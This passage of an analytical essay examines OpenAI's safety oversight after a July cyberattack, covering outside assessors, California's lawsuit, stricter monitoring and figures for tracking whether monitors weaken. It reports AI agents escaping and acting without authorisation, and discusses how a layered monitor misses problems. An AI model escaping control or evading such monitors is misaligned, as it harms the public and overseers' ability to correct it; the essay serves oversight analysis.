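| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
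| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

This is considerably more outside scrutiny than the six days on site after the July attack. Some terms also protect the assessors. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

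Critics object that this isn't what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to OpenAI's influence over who the assessors are and whom they may speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but considers the assessors' access far below an employee's. He reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired see the terms as a retreat from the pledge. The three have a grievance against the company but also know how it works with outsiders. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week there, auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access.

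thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which may be the most serious omission. SUBSAFE's auditors do check compliance, and that is how the Navy discovered its own complacency. Even an excellent expert study of one training run could miss that staff had exempted another run from monitoring.

The engagements are also short. If Apollo started when it signed, its four-month engagement ends in March 2027. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a second study in early 2027, and METR has a preliminary agreement for a broader assessment of the monitors, but its scope is not yet settled. OpenAI could therefore end this outside scrutiny by not renewing the engagements, much as the Cyber Safety Review Board lost its members and got no new ones.

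### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced the assessors. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the test environment was flawed and lacked proper oversight. Bonta says the company's culture put growth ahead of safety and that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. No court has ruled on the allegations.

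OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California was singling the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He cited the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

The case could affect whether the new safeguards last, because California wants a court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. SUBSAFE's shipyards have a rule that their own managers cannot change. OpenAI currently has no such rule, but a court order with specific monitoring requirements would give it one.

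But the lawsuit could also discourage candour. Bonta uses OpenAI's October disclosure about altered monitoring as evidence against it, along with the company's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that looks for such problems and publishes them gives its opponents evidence they would not have against a competitor that didn't look. However, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, and AI companies have disclosed some escapes only after outside researchers found them. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce the advantage of staying quiet.

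### Tighter rules, but no test of time

Most of what OpenAI changed between August and December made its safeguards stricter. It now monitors more work, pauses by default after a serious alarm, and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, also argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. British law has required oil companies to present safety cases since the 1990s, whereas OpenAI described its own version as an aspiration.

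The evidence of loosening is weaker. The break-up of the Preparedness team is in dispute, and the gap between "all" and "most" workloads may have an innocent explanation. The assessors' access is less than was pledged, but it did not replace anything stronger. Ending the two pauses wasn't a relaxation either, since OpenAI had presented them as time to make repairs.

After less than five months, it is too soon to tell whether any of this will last. Five months after Challenger, NASA had not yet created its new safety office, and five months after Three Mile Island, the nuclear executives had not formally founded INPO. Complacency in the SUBSAFE program came to light after two decades, and Congress loosened the bank rules after eight years. Even flood insurance, which people dropped quickly, was most popular a year after the flood.

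OpenAI has not had a quiet period either. It had another escape in September, disclosed the altered monitors in October and faced a lawsuit in November. By late October it had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. False confidence and forgetting have had little chance to set in, although cost pressure could begin at any time. OpenAI seems aware of that pressure. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed that leading developers agree on limits to capability, with proof that they can monitor a model as the first condition for going further. Shared limits would keep careful companies from losing ground to careless ones, but until they exist, OpenAI bears the cost of its monitoring alone.

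### Figures to watch

The most useful figure would be the share of its tool-using workloads that OpenAI monitors, broken down by model capability, because a single overall percentage could stay high while the company exempted a few dangerous tests. The figure should also count runs that started with monitoring and lost it.

If the monitoring overhead fell from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, engineers might have made the monitors more efficient, or the monitors might be examining less. OpenAI already collects data that could help to distinguish the two. The first layer of its system checks for worrying patterns inside the model, and a random 5 per cent of the traffic that this layer passes as harmless still goes to a second reviewer. If that reviewer finds three real problems in the sample, the first layer has probably missed about 60, and the second reviewer never saw about 57 of them. This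 is a continuous proof test of the first layer, although it can reveal only problems that the second reviewer recognises. If the overhead fell and the estimated number of misses stayed low, there would be little reason to worry.

It would also help to know how many severe alarms led to a pause, and how many of them staff dismissed within their 30 minutes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that flags raised during training inform decisions to continue or modify a run. This gives the monitors influence, but it also gives people with a deadline a reason to prefer monitors that flag less. A drop in alarms would be reassuring only if outside assessors planted known misbehaviour and the monitors detected as much of it as before.
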